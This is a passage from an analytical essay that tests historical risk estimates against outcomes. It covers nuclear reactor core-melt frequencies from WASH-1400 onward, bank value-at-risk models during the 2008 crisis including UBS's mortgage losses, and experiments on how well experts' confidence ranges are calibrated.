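The study's summary compared nuclear power with everyday dangers, stating, for example, that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated" but did not know by how much.

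Lewis's group found mistakes in both directions. The study had probably underestimated the danger of common-cause failures, and the group was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. But Rasmussen's team had also used many of the regulator's cautious assumptions and had given operators no credit for improvising, which they had done successfully during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The group also criticized the study's statistics, which included some methods that were wrong, and found it very hard to follow any calculation through the report.

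One member, Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience. American reactors had by then run for perhaps 450 reactor-years without a core melt, which gives a limit of about 1 in 150 per reactor-year by the rule of three.

Lewis said in a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. According to the NRC's own history, the agency disowned the study's summary and told its staff to use probabilistic risk assessment cautiously.

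EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity companies, replied by publishing a statistical report by the contractor Science Applications. The contractor argued that the study could have underestimated the risk by a factor of less than 4, and was more likely to have overestimated the average risk, by a factor of 12. But it also concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which is close to what Lewis's group had said. Science Applications had helped to quantify the fault trees and event trees in the original study, so it was partly defending its own work.

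*WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper named after the study's document number, repeated the limit of a factor of 4, drawing on the experience of American and foreign power reactors and US Navy reactors. A factor of 4 would make the risk 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher risk with 95% confidence would take 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt, but the world's power reactors had run for only about 2,000 by 1980. The claim must therefore have depended on a weaker standard of proof or on something besides the accident record.

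### Three Mile Island

A core melted at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, about two months after the NRC had distanced itself from the study. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a forum post, gives the operating experience at the time as 500 reactor-years. This figure is plausible for the United States, where about 50 plants had accumulated some 200 reactor-years by 1975, but the world total was much higher. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%.

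The accident was strong evidence against the old figure of one in a million per reactor-year, but only moderate evidence against the central estimate of the study that replaced it. At the old figure, the chance of a core melt within 500 reactor-years was only 1 in 2,000. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, it was 12%. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives totals that imply about 860 American reactor-years before 1980, which would raise the chance under the study's central estimate to about 4%.

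The cause of the accident can also be used to argue for or against the study. After equipment failures, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor slowly lost cooling water. The operators did not recognize this and cut back the emergency cooling. The study's defenders point out that Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had singled out the same dangers six months before the accident and complained that the NRC paid too little attention to them in its research and regulation. The match therefore does not seem to have been picked out afterwards from the study's many volumes and thousands of accident paths.

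Critics reply that the study missed the reason the leak became a meltdown. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, equipment failures helped prevent the operators from recognizing the plant's condition, and deficient training had left them unprepared. Benjamin's group, which studied underestimated risks for NASA, mainly blames the control room's inadequate diagnostic equipment. Rasmussen's team had not included that factor when they estimated how often emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core.

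Each argument is right about a different part of the calculation. The event tree had a branch for a small leak followed by a failure of emergency cooling. The probability on that branch was too low if it allowed for broken pumps and forgotten steps but not for operators who misread the situation and turned down a working cooling system. The study was therefore more useful as a list of dangers to work on than for its exact odds, but the NRC had made little use of the list before the accident.

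### Counting the accidents

Benjamin and colleagues compare the study's prediction with the simplest worldwide count, which is three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, one would expect 0.75 accidents, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. The observed rate of 1 in 5,000 is four times the study's central estimate but just within its range.

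A count that stops soon after an accident makes the risk look higher than one that includes the quiet years afterwards. The total of 15,000 reactor-years dates from shortly after Fukushima. Raju, using IAEA records, gives 15,247 at the end of 2012. With around 440 reactors in service since then, the total by late 2026 should be about 21,000. If no other core has melted, the study's figure implies 1.05 expected accidents, and the chance of three or more rises to 9%.

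The definition of an accident makes much more difference. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, added a 1967 accident at a power reactor in Dumfries, Scotland, for a total of four in 14,766 reactor-years. Raju left it out but included two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, for a total of six. Wheatley and colleagues kept to the three famous accidents but counted the three melted reactors at Fukushima separately. The table shows the probability of at least that many events if the true frequency were 1 in 20,000.

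| What is counted | Number | Chance in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance in 21,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three famous accidents | 3 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 11 |
| Rose and Sweeting's accidents | 4 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 45 |
| Reactors damaged in the three famous accidents | 5 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 220 |
| Raju's accidents | 6 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Reactors damaged in Raju's accidents | 8 | 1 in 780,000 | 1 in 69,000 |

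The rows that count reactors make the significance test look much stronger than it is, because the calculation treats every event as independent and one tsunami damaged three reactors at Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting counted them as one accident for this reason. Raju counted them separately because each reactor also contributes its own operating years to the total, which is the right way to estimate how many reactors will be damaged on average.

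The longer lists also include smaller events. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, about 50 kg of fuel melted, whereas the core of a large reactor holds about 100 tons of uranium. Rasmussen's team estimated the frequency of accidents in which the core melts, so a partial melt in a few fuel channels does not clearly contradict their prediction.

Experimental and military reactors raise the count further. Raju mentions a list of 25 core-damage accidents of every kind, including one at a demonstration reactor near Detroit in 1966 and one at an experimental reactor at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969. Dividing 25 by 15,000 reactor-years would give 1 in 600, but those years cover only power reactors. A fair estimate would also need the running time of experimental and military reactors. Even then, it would be a poor guide to the risk of an established commercial design, because engineers build experimental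 reactors to try out things they do not yet understand.

Rose and Sweeting's count gives a frequency of 1 in 3,700, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. The study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 is outside that interval, but would be inside it if they had left out a little-known 1967 accident in Dumfries. The case against that estimate for the world as a whole can therefore depend on whether one counts that accident.

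### American reactors and everyone else's

Chernobyl is the hardest of the three accidents to use as a test. Its reactor was a Soviet design without the containment building that surrounded American reactors, and the accident happened during an experiment on how the plant would behave in an emergency. The Reactor Safety Study never claimed to cover such a reactor. Including Chernobyl tests whether the American figure applies worldwide, a claim Rasmussen's team had not made.

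The accident was still relevant to the method. Benjamin and colleagues attribute it to errors of commission, in which people do something harmful rather than forget to do something necessary. Analysts can list the steps an operator might skip because the procedures are written down. The harmful things an operator might do instead are almost unlimited, and risk analyses of the time usually left them out. American reactors were also vulnerable to such errors, as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling.

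The fairest test of the study uses American reactors alone. Wheatley and colleagues count about 4,300 reactor-years in the United States, with one core melt. If the chance of a melt is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in that time is 19%, so the American record is consistent with the study. Adding Western Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India brings the total to 12,600 reactor-years and two accidents, Three Mile Island and Fukushima. The chance of two or more is then 13%. This larger group excludes Soviet designs but includes some reactors of other types.

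Benjamin and colleagues also separate the accidents by cause. They argue that only Fukushima came from a risk analysts already knew about, which would make the rate from known risks about 1 in 15,000, close to the study's prediction. On this view, the study estimated the risks it covered accurately, but the true risk when it was published was 4 to 10 times higher than predicted because it omitted others. The tenfold figure comes from the two core melts in the first 4,000 reactor-years or so, one of which was Chernobyl. It is also easier to sort accidents into known and unknown causes after they happen, and one accident is far too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 15,000.

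### Near misses as evidence

Core melts are so rare that counting them reveals changes in safety very slowly. Analysts can learn more from the record by studying precursors, near misses that would have damaged a core if something else had also gone wrong. The tsunami that caused the Fukushima Daiichi disaster, for example, also flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and its operators prevented core damage.

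For each precursor, analysts estimate the conditional probability that the same situation would have ended in core damage. They add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years to get a core damage frequency. Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years there were ten precursors with a 1 in 1,000 chance each and one with a 1 in 50 chance. The sum is 0.03, which gives a frequency of about 1 in 33,000 per reactor-year, even though no core was damaged.

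Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC used this approach to estimate a rate of about one core melt per 430 reactor-years for American reactors between 1969 and 1979. That is more than 40 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The NRC's rate predicts about one core melt in 500 reactor-years, which matches what happened. But the agreement is partly circular, because the NRC gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1. The same situation would not always have melted the core, since the relief valve might have closed.

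Wheatley and colleagues found that the American estimate fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island. They credit new equipment and the lessons in the NRC's action plan. They also made rough estimates for other parts of the world:

| Region | Reactor-years | Frequency without the major accident | Frequency with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, whole period | 4,300 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
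| United States, since 1980 | 3,440 | 1 in 17,000 | No major accident |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1 in 9,000 | No major accident |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 740 |
| Eastern Europe, including the former USSR | 2,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,100 |

The American figure since 1980 happens to match the 1 in 17,000 in Rasmussen's draft. This could mean the study was too optimistic about the reactors of the 1970s and about right for the improved reactors that followed.

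Precursor estimates are not fully independent of the calculations they are meant to check, because analysts usually take the conditional probabilities from a PRA. For events outside the United States, Wheatley and colleagues had to derive these probabilities from each event's score on an international severity scale, and they call the results very imprecise. A good record of near misses can also mislead. Without the events caused by the 2011 tsunami, Japan's group would have looked only slightly worse than western Europe, because ordinary equipment failures are little help in predicting the height of the next tsunami.

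Comparing precursors with the models can still expose gaps. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC review which found that 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the agency's own risk models. PRAs had thousands of extra branches by then but were evidently still incomplete. The PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland contains 21,730 basic events and takes up more than 10,000 pages.

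### Have reactors become safer?

Defenders of modern PRAs object that a worldwide average mixes old reactors with new ones and well-run fleets with badly run ones. In a PRA, analysts calculate the risk of a particular plant at a particular time and update the calculation when the plant changes. Later results vary widely. Rose and Sweeting cite average estimates for American and German reactors from 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 250,000. An accident at one of the worst plants would be weak evidence about the risk at one of the best.

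Wheatley and colleagues accept that averages do not apply to individual plants, but defend pooling. Most reactors belong to the same generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar dangers, such as leaks, power cuts and floods. Every major accident also had forerunners elsewhere, which would be surprising if plants had little in common. Without pooling, the estimates would be almost impossible to test, because no single reactor will run for more than a few decades.

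Evidence of improvement is strong for the United States and weaker elsewhere. Rose and Sweeting examined a list of 99 nuclear power accidents and incidents, most of them much less serious than a core melt. The yearly chance of such an accident or incident at any given reactor fell from about 1 in 100 in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010, a much smaller drop than the hundredfold one in Wheatley and colleagues' precursor estimates. A list of 16 more serious events showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years.

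Neither list is a good sample, because both depend on which accidents became public. The longer one contains 54 American accidents, while the rate in other countries would predict about 15. Either American reactors had far more accidents or, as seems quite possible, Americans reported more of them. The precursor estimates are probably better evidence on core damage because they weight each event by how close it came to core damage, and dangerous events could become much rarer even if small incidents became only slightly rarer.

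### The figures for new reactors

Manufacturers now claim far lower core damage frequencies than the Reactor Safety Study did. Raju lists 1 in 1.4 million reactor-years for the EPR, from the French company Areva, and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. Officials at India's nuclear power company gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. A former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of an accident there at "1-in-infinity".

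Raju tested these claims against past accidents with Bayes' theorem, which updates a starting belief with evidence. He first assumed that all accident frequencies were equally likely. Let *λ* be the claimed frequency, *T* the total reactor-years and *n* the number of accidents. When *λT* is small, the probability that the true frequency is no higher than the claim is approximately (*λT*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1)!. For the EPR, *λT* is about 0.011, so with eight damaged reactors the probability is about 5 in a trillion trillion. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises it to about 3 in a billion billion.

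This shows that the average reactor of the past was not as safe as an EPR is supposed to be, but the manufacturers had not claimed that it was. They say that their new designs are much safer. Raju tried to allow for this by letting the accident frequency fall steadily as the industry gained experience. The probability for the EPR was still no higher than about 1 in 100 billion. (He dates Three Mile Island two years too early, but this hardly affects the result.)

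However, Raju assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. The EPR's claimed frequency is about 740 times lower than the historical average in his data, so his model almost ruled out the claim before he considered any accidents. Someone who thinks new safety systems could reduce the risk a thousandfold will not accept this assumption. Raju's calculation is much better evidence against using the manufacturers' figures for existing reactors than against the figures for the new designs themselves.

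International guidelines set a more modest target for new plants, at most 1 accident per 100,000 reactor-years, which is easier to test. Wheatley and colleagues note that this rate would produce an average of 0.15 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The chance of three or more would be only about 1 in 2,000. The world's reactors have clearly not met that standard on average, although the best plants today might.

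Raju also argues that the industry's position on legal liability shows it does not trust its own risk estimates. This evidence is weaker, because a company might reasonably refuse unlimited liability even for a very unlikely accident if the damages could bankrupt it.

No operating record will confirm the manufacturers' claims in time to be useful. By the rule of three, showing that the EPR's core damage frequency is below 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without core damage, or more than 9,000 years with a fleet the size of today's. The claims therefore depend on how complete the calculations are. Westinghouse attributes only a small part of its estimate for the AP1000 to floods, earthquakes and other external hazards. If analysts had missed a single kind of flood that damages the core once in 100,000 years, the true frequency of core damage would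 be about 20 times the published one.

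## Bank value-at-risk models before and during 2008

Banks usually estimate trading risk with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small stated share of days, such as 1 in 100. A bank can check this estimate about 250 times a year, whereas nobody can check a reactor's core damage frequency within a working lifetime. Large banks began using VaR in the early 1990s. Since 1998, international rules have let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses, so a lower VaR has meant a lower capital requirement.

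### How a bank calculates and tests its VaR

If *L* is tomorrow's loss, the 99% VaR is the amount for which Pr(*L* > VaR) = 0.01. Most banks calculate it by historical simulation, in which they apply the market moves of past days to the positions they hold now. Suppose that the moves of ten past days would have changed the value of a $100 million portfolio by these percentages:

+0.4, −0.3, +0.9, −1.2, +0.1, −0.6, +0.7, −2.1, +0.2, −0.1

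The loss was greater than 1.2% on one day in ten, so the 90% VaR is $1.2 million. A 99% VaR needs far more data. With 500 days of data, the bank would use the sixth-worst loss, because losses were larger on five days, or 1% of the total.

Before VaR, managers might cap the amount a trading desk could put into one currency, or make the desk sell after it had lost a set sum. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2009) explains that VaR limits were attractive because they let managers compare the risk of shares and currencies on a single scale, and act before a loss instead of after it.

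To test a VaR model on past results (backtesting), analysts first count the exceptions, which are days when the trading loss exceeded the VaR. A bank with an accurate 99% VaR should have 2 or 3 exceptions in 250 trading days. By chance, it has an 8% probability of having none and an 11% probability of having five or more, so one year's count is only a rough test.

Analysts also check the timing of exceptions. An accurate 99% model should produce five exceptions scattered over two years, whereas five in one week suggest that the bank was slow to notice that markets had become more dangerous. According to Berkowitz and colleagues, nothing the bank knew when it calculated its VaR should help predict an exception.

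### Too cautious until 2007

Banks' VaR figures were mostly too high before the crisis. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, a Federal Reserve study, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) review earlier research, which found that six large American banks overestimated their risk between 1998 and 2000. The losses that did exceed VaR clustered in the turmoil after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Studies of Canadian, European and American banks over various periods from 1999 to early 2007 also found that VaR was too high. Part of the reason was that banks compared VaR, which covers only changes in the value of their positions, with trading results that also included fees and interest. This income hid some of the losses.

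The Swiss bank UBS, an extreme case, had 16 exceptions at 99% in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. An accurate model would have produced about 21 exceptions between January 1999 and June 2007, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing none. UBS's VaR was therefore clearly too high for more than eight years, then far too low for three months. Because 16 exceptions is slightly fewer than expected over the whole period, the model would have passed a test that only counted exceptions.

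*VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report on the same quarter, treats the exceptions at five banks as a reason to doubt their models. However, three of the banks reported VaR at the 95% level, where exceptions should be five times as common as at the 99% level. The last column below shows how likely each bank's number of exceptions was if its VaR was accurate, assuming 63 trading days and independent losses.

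| Bank | Level | Exceptions expected | Exceptions reported | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3.2 | 3 | 62% |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 3.2 | 5 | 21% |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 3.2 | 10 | 1 in 900 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 0.6 | 7 | 1 in 300,000 |
| UBS | 99% | 0.6 | 16 | Less than 1 in a million billion |

Lehman's three exceptions, days when its losses exceeded the value-at-risk estimate, were no evidence against its model. Lehman was bankrupt a year later, which shows that a good backtest is weak evidence that a bank will survive.

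### Five American banks

O'Brien and Szerszen used confidential daily data from five large American banks, including each bank's 99% VaR and its actual trading result. For most of the banks, the data ran from the early 2000s through the main events of the crisis, which they date as starting in June 2007. They tested whether losses exceeded VaR on 1% of days and whether those days came in clusters. They also tested whether a higher VaR tended to be followed by a larger gain or loss the next day, as it should be if VaR tracks risk.

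The table gives the exception rates and shows each bank's average VaR as a percentage of the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days. An accurate VaR would be close to 100%.

| Bank | Exception rate before the crisis | Exception rate in the crisis | Average VaR before, as a share of the actual 1% loss | Average VaR in the crisis, as a share of the actual 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
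| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 180% | 60% |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 230% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 180% | 80% |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 350% | 30% |
| 5 | Too little data | 2.7% | Too little data | 50% |

Over the two periods combined, the exception rate was not significantly different from 1% at four of the five banks. The test for clustering gave a very different result, because nearly all the exceptions at every bank fell in the crisis. The banks' figures were about right on average only because they overestimated risk for years before the crisis and severely underestimated it during the crisis. This average accuracy was of little use, since a bank needs its capital when losses are large.

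During the crisis, exceptions clearly clustered at banks 1, 4 and 5. The evidence of clustering was weaker at bank 3. Bank 2 had exceptions on one day in ten, which was so frequent that the tests found no clusters.

The banks' VaR figures adjusted too slowly. During the crisis, swings lasting less than a quarter of a year accounted for 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of daily trading results, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in VaR. Banks used about three years of market data on average, and the data were typically a month out of date. With 750 days of data, the 99% VaR is about the eighth-worst loss. Seven disastrous days at the start of a crisis would therefore raise it only to the worst loss of the calm years.

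To find out whether the banks could have done better, O'Brien and Szerszen built several alternative models from each bank's past trading results. The most successful were GARCH models, which give more weight to recent volatility. The basic version forecasts the variance of tomorrow's result, σ²ₜ₊₁, as

σ²ₜ₊₁ = *b*₀ + *b*₁σ²ₜ + *b*₂ε²ₜ

where σ²ₜ is the forecast for today, εₜ is the difference between today's result and the expected one, and the *b*s are constants estimated from the data. One large surprise immediately raises tomorrow's VaR, which then falls gradually if markets calm down.

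This model's exception rate averaged 0.9% before the crisis. During the crisis it was well above 1%, but it was lower on average than the banks' own rates, and the exceptions showed little clustering. The improvement was greatest at banks 2 and 4. So a simple formula that didn't use a bank's current positions could outperform the bank's own model, which suggests much of the error was avoidable. But the formula also responded too strongly to single large losses, and managers can't use it to identify dangerous positions.

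The banks' own models were still somewhat useful. At banks 1, 3 and 5, a higher VaR tended to precede larger gains and losses, even during the crisis. Banks 2 and 4 showed no detectable relationship. The choice of historical simulation doesn't explain the difference, because two of the first three banks and one of the other two used it in its standard form.

### Goldman Sachs and 25 standard deviations

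David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, made the best-known remark about risk models in the crisis. In August 2007, when one of the bank's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year, he said that Goldman had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row."

The standard deviation measures how widely results typically spread around their average. Under a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, large deviations become rare extremely quickly. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how long one should wait for a daily loss of a given size, at 250 trading days a year:

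| Size of loss, in standard deviations | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44 trading days |
| 3 | 3 years |
| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Commentators had described Viniar's losses as events expected once in 100,000 years. The correct figure is about once in 10^135 years, and Viniar had described several such losses in a row. Dowd and colleagues concluded that investors had to decide whether their managers were incredibly unlucky or incompetent.

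*How Unlucky Is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd et al., 2008) dismissed the objection that real losses have "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are much more common than the bell curve implies. It argued that even if fat tails made a 25-standard-deviation loss 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely, the loss would still be practically impossible. But some fat-tailed distributions raise the probability by far more than that. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares the normal distribution with one in which probabilities shrink much more slowly (Student's *t* distribution with a tail exponent of 2). A loss of ten units of scale, the equivalent of ten standard deviations, then has a probability of 1 in 203. By the same formula, a loss of 25 units has a probability of about 1 in 1,250, or once in five years of trading.

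That distribution has unusually fat tails, and Goldman's fund may not have followed it. But the example shows that a loss this large is stronger evidence of a faulty model than of bad luck. Even someone who gave the fat-tailed distribution only one chance in ten billion of being right should prefer it after a single loss of ten standard deviations.

In January 2015, the Swiss franc jumped after Switzerland stopped holding down its exchange rate. *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models* (Kay, 2015) reports that Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, gave the same kind of explanation, calling the jump a "twenty standard deviation" event. While a central bank holds an exchange rate steady, the rate's measured standard deviation is tiny, so almost any move after the policy ends looks enormous. The past data gave very little indication of how likely the central bank was to end the policy.

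Viniar's remark is weaker evidence against VaR than people often assume. He was describing a hedge fund, and Goldman's trading losses exceeded its 95% VaR a fairly ordinary number of times that quarter. VaR also doesn't require a normal distribution. Historical simulation doesn't use one, but it can only reproduce the kinds of days in its data.

### The mortgage securities at UBS

The largest losses at UBS came from positions to which its VaR model had assigned almost no risk. The bank wrote down about $42.8 billion on American mortgages and related debt between 2007 and mid-2008. In April 2008 it published a report to shareholders on the causes. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the country's banking regulator, confirmed the report's main conclusions that autumn in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

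About half of the write-downs, $21.7 billion, were on the top layers of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools securities and divides the claims on the pool into layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses, and the highest, called "super senior", loses money only after all the layers below it have been wiped out. Many of the securities in these CDOs were backed by mortgages to people with poor credit.

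Suppose the super senior layer makes up $60 of a $100 pool and takes losses only after the layers below it have lost their $40. If the pool loses $30, the super senior layer loses nothing. If the pool loses $70, the super senior layer loses $30, or half its value. A long record without losses is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the layers below would have absorbed any moderate loss. A nationwide fall in house prices can damage many of the underlying mortgages at once, much as one flood disabled the generators at Fukushima.

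Rating agencies gave the super senior layers their top grade, AAA. These layers seemed so safe that they paid very little interest, which made them hard to sell, so UBS kept about $50 billion of them. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, UBS's risk measures relied heavily on the AAA rating and treated the holdings as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added nothing to the total. Key risk reports therefore left them out, and most business lines had no separate limit on their face value.

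Hedges concealed more of the risk. Senior managers saw only net positions, so they did not see CDOs that UBS considered fully hedged. Some of these hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. If UBS had hedged all $50 billion this way, it would have recovered at most $2 billion.

Data from the calm years before the crisis made risk estimates too low. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary of the shareholder report, says that UBS based its VaR and its stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth". Stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a specific bad scenario, so they could have made up for VaR's dependence on recent data. But UBS had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and the actual shocks were larger than any it had tested.

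UBS also assumed that it could sell the asset-backed securities in its treasury's reserve of cash-like investments within a month at an acceptable price. When buyers disappeared, it lost $1.99 billion on this reserve. The portfolio's origin shows how much the bank trusted ratings. According to the shareholder report, quoted in Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, the portfolio began in late 2002 or early 2003, after UBS's credit controllers had lowered their rating of Japan. The traders had to reduce their Japanese holdings and bought American asset-backed securities instead.

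A one-day VaR is poorly suited to assets that take months to sell. To get the ten-day VaR that regulators required, banks typically multiplied the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.2, according to Berkowitz and colleagues. This works if daily price changes are independent and equally variable. If prices instead fall by the same amount every day for ten days, the loss is ten times the daily loss, and a bank that can't find a buyer bears all of it.

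UBS had some internal warnings. Its analysts published research on the deteriorating market for risky mortgages, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Its internal auditors told a risk committee that the upper layers of a CDO could lose their protection suddenly. The committee asked for a deeper study, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk controllers had recognized the danger and deliberately ignored it. UBS was still adding super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007.

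### Was VaR misused or wrong?

Defenders of VaR can argue that UBS misused it. A 99% VaR is a loss that the bank should expect to exceed two or three times a year, so it is not a worst case. UBS also treated a CDO's rating as equivalent to a company's and reported hedged positions as zero. Its stress tests, which were meant to cover extreme losses, failed too. With the same inputs, almost any other risk measure would also have been reassuring.

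According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, UBS removed its American mortgage positions from its VaR calculation in early 2008 and said that VaR was neither an adequate measure of such illiquid positions nor a suitable way to control them. UBS was probably right, but removing a bank's most troubled assets from the calculation may also reduce the number of exceptions without making the bank any safer.

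The defence fits UBS's mortgage losses fairly well, but it doesn't explain the results at the five American banks. VaR is meant only to give a loss that a bank will exceed on 1% of days, and O'Brien and Szerszen tested it on that. During the crisis, the banks' losses exceeded their VaR estimates between 2.7 and 10 times that often.

VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses beyond the cut-off are, and accurate data would not fix this. In the ten-day example above, the worst loss could have been 21% instead of 2.1%, and the 90% VaR would still have been $1.2 million. At bank 2, the worst loss in the crisis exceeded that day's VaR by 38 times the bank's average VaR.

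A trader can exploit this flaw by selling insurance against a rare market crash. The trader might earn $10,000 on 199 days out of 200 and lose $10 million on the other, for an average loss of about $8 million every 200 days. But the chance of a loss on any day is only 0.5%, so a perfectly accurate 99% VaR shows no risk.

Basak and Shapiro argued in a theoretical paper, cited by Berkowitz and colleagues, that VaR limits can encourage traders to take excessive risks because the limits ignore the size of extreme losses. In a reply that Berkowitz and colleagues also cite, Cuoco, He and Issaenko showed that if a bank keeps recalculating VaR as conditions change, a trader with a VaR limit always takes less risk than one without. That result depends on prompt recalculation, but O'Brien and Szerszen found that banks took months to adjust.

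### Expected shortfall

The main alternative to VaR is expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, such as the worst 1%. For the trader selling crash insurance, half of the worst 1% of days are crash days and half are ordinary, so the 99% expected shortfall is about $5 million. In the ten-day example, the 90% expected shortfall is the single worst loss, $2.1 million, and it would have been $21 million if that loss had been 21%.

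Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than value-at-risk because it depends on the rarest losses. With 500 days of data, a 99% expected shortfall is an average of only five losses. If the crash that ruins the insurance trader has a 1 in 200 chance each day, there is a 29% chance that a year of data contains no crash. Historical simulation would then put the expected shortfall at zero as well. Expected shortfall would also not have revealed the risk in UBS's CDOs if the model still treated them as nearly riskless.

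O'Brien and Szerszen estimated expected shortfall for the banks they studied with a GARCH model designed for extreme losses. Before the crisis, the estimates were reasonably close to the average loss on days when losses exceeded the model's VaR. During the crisis, losses on such days were much larger than estimated. They suggested supplementing statistical models with stress tests, though UBS's experience shows that these help only if managers accept unpleasant scenarios.

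In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international capital standards, replaced the 99% VaR with a 97.5% expected shortfall in its rules for trading risk. Under a normal distribution the two are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters mainly for portfolios whose losses have fat tails. The Committee kept the 99% VaR for backtesting, so banks that use their own models must still count their exceptions.

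## Experiments on the confidence of experts

Almost every risk estimate depends partly on judgment. An analyst at Johnson Space Center judged a fractured booster casing to be a "remote" possibility, and managers at UBS judged which stress tests were realistic. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested such judgments by asking people about quantities whose true values are known or soon will be. In a typical test of calibration, experts give a range for each quantity that should have a 50% chance of containing the true value, and researchers count how many of the ranges do.

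### The embankment near Boston

In 1974 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology piled earth onto an embankment north of Boston until it collapsed. Seven experts predicted how many feet of extra earth this would take. Each gave a best estimate and a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. The best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, but the embankment failed after the team had added 18.7 feet. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007) reviews them.

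| Ranges | Expected to contain 18.7 feet | Did contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven experts, 50% ranges | 3 or 4 | 0 |
| Seven experts, minimum to maximum | Nearly all | 3 |
| 26 audience members, 50% ranges | 13 | 16 |

If seven well-calibrated experts made independent errors, the chance that all their 50% ranges would miss is 1 in 128. But these experts were predicting the same event, so one surprising property of the soil could have misled several of them. They also gave minimum and maximum values, but for some experts the range between these was no wider than their 50% range. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that "minimum" and "maximum" mean almost nothing without a stated probability.

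The audience did better than the experts despite having much less time to prepare. Christian is unsure why. Perhaps the audience knew they were guessing and gave wider ranges.

Some retellings of the exercise make the experts' failure look much worse. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) describes the ranges as 95% limits, whereas Christian gives them as 50% ranges, as does *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a review of research on how people judge risk.

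On average the experts were also too cautious, since the embankment held more earth than they predicted. But even an expert who guesses too high as often as too low can badly understate the risk of failure by giving too narrow a range. Suppose an engineer expects an embankment to fail at 20 feet of fill, gives a 50% range of 18 to 22 feet, and plans to stop at 10 feet. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a collapse by 10 feet is about 1 in 2,700. If the range should have been twice as wide, from 16 to 24 feet, the chance is about 1 in 22. Someone who checked only the best estimate would miss this mistake, because the estimate is 20 feet in both cases.

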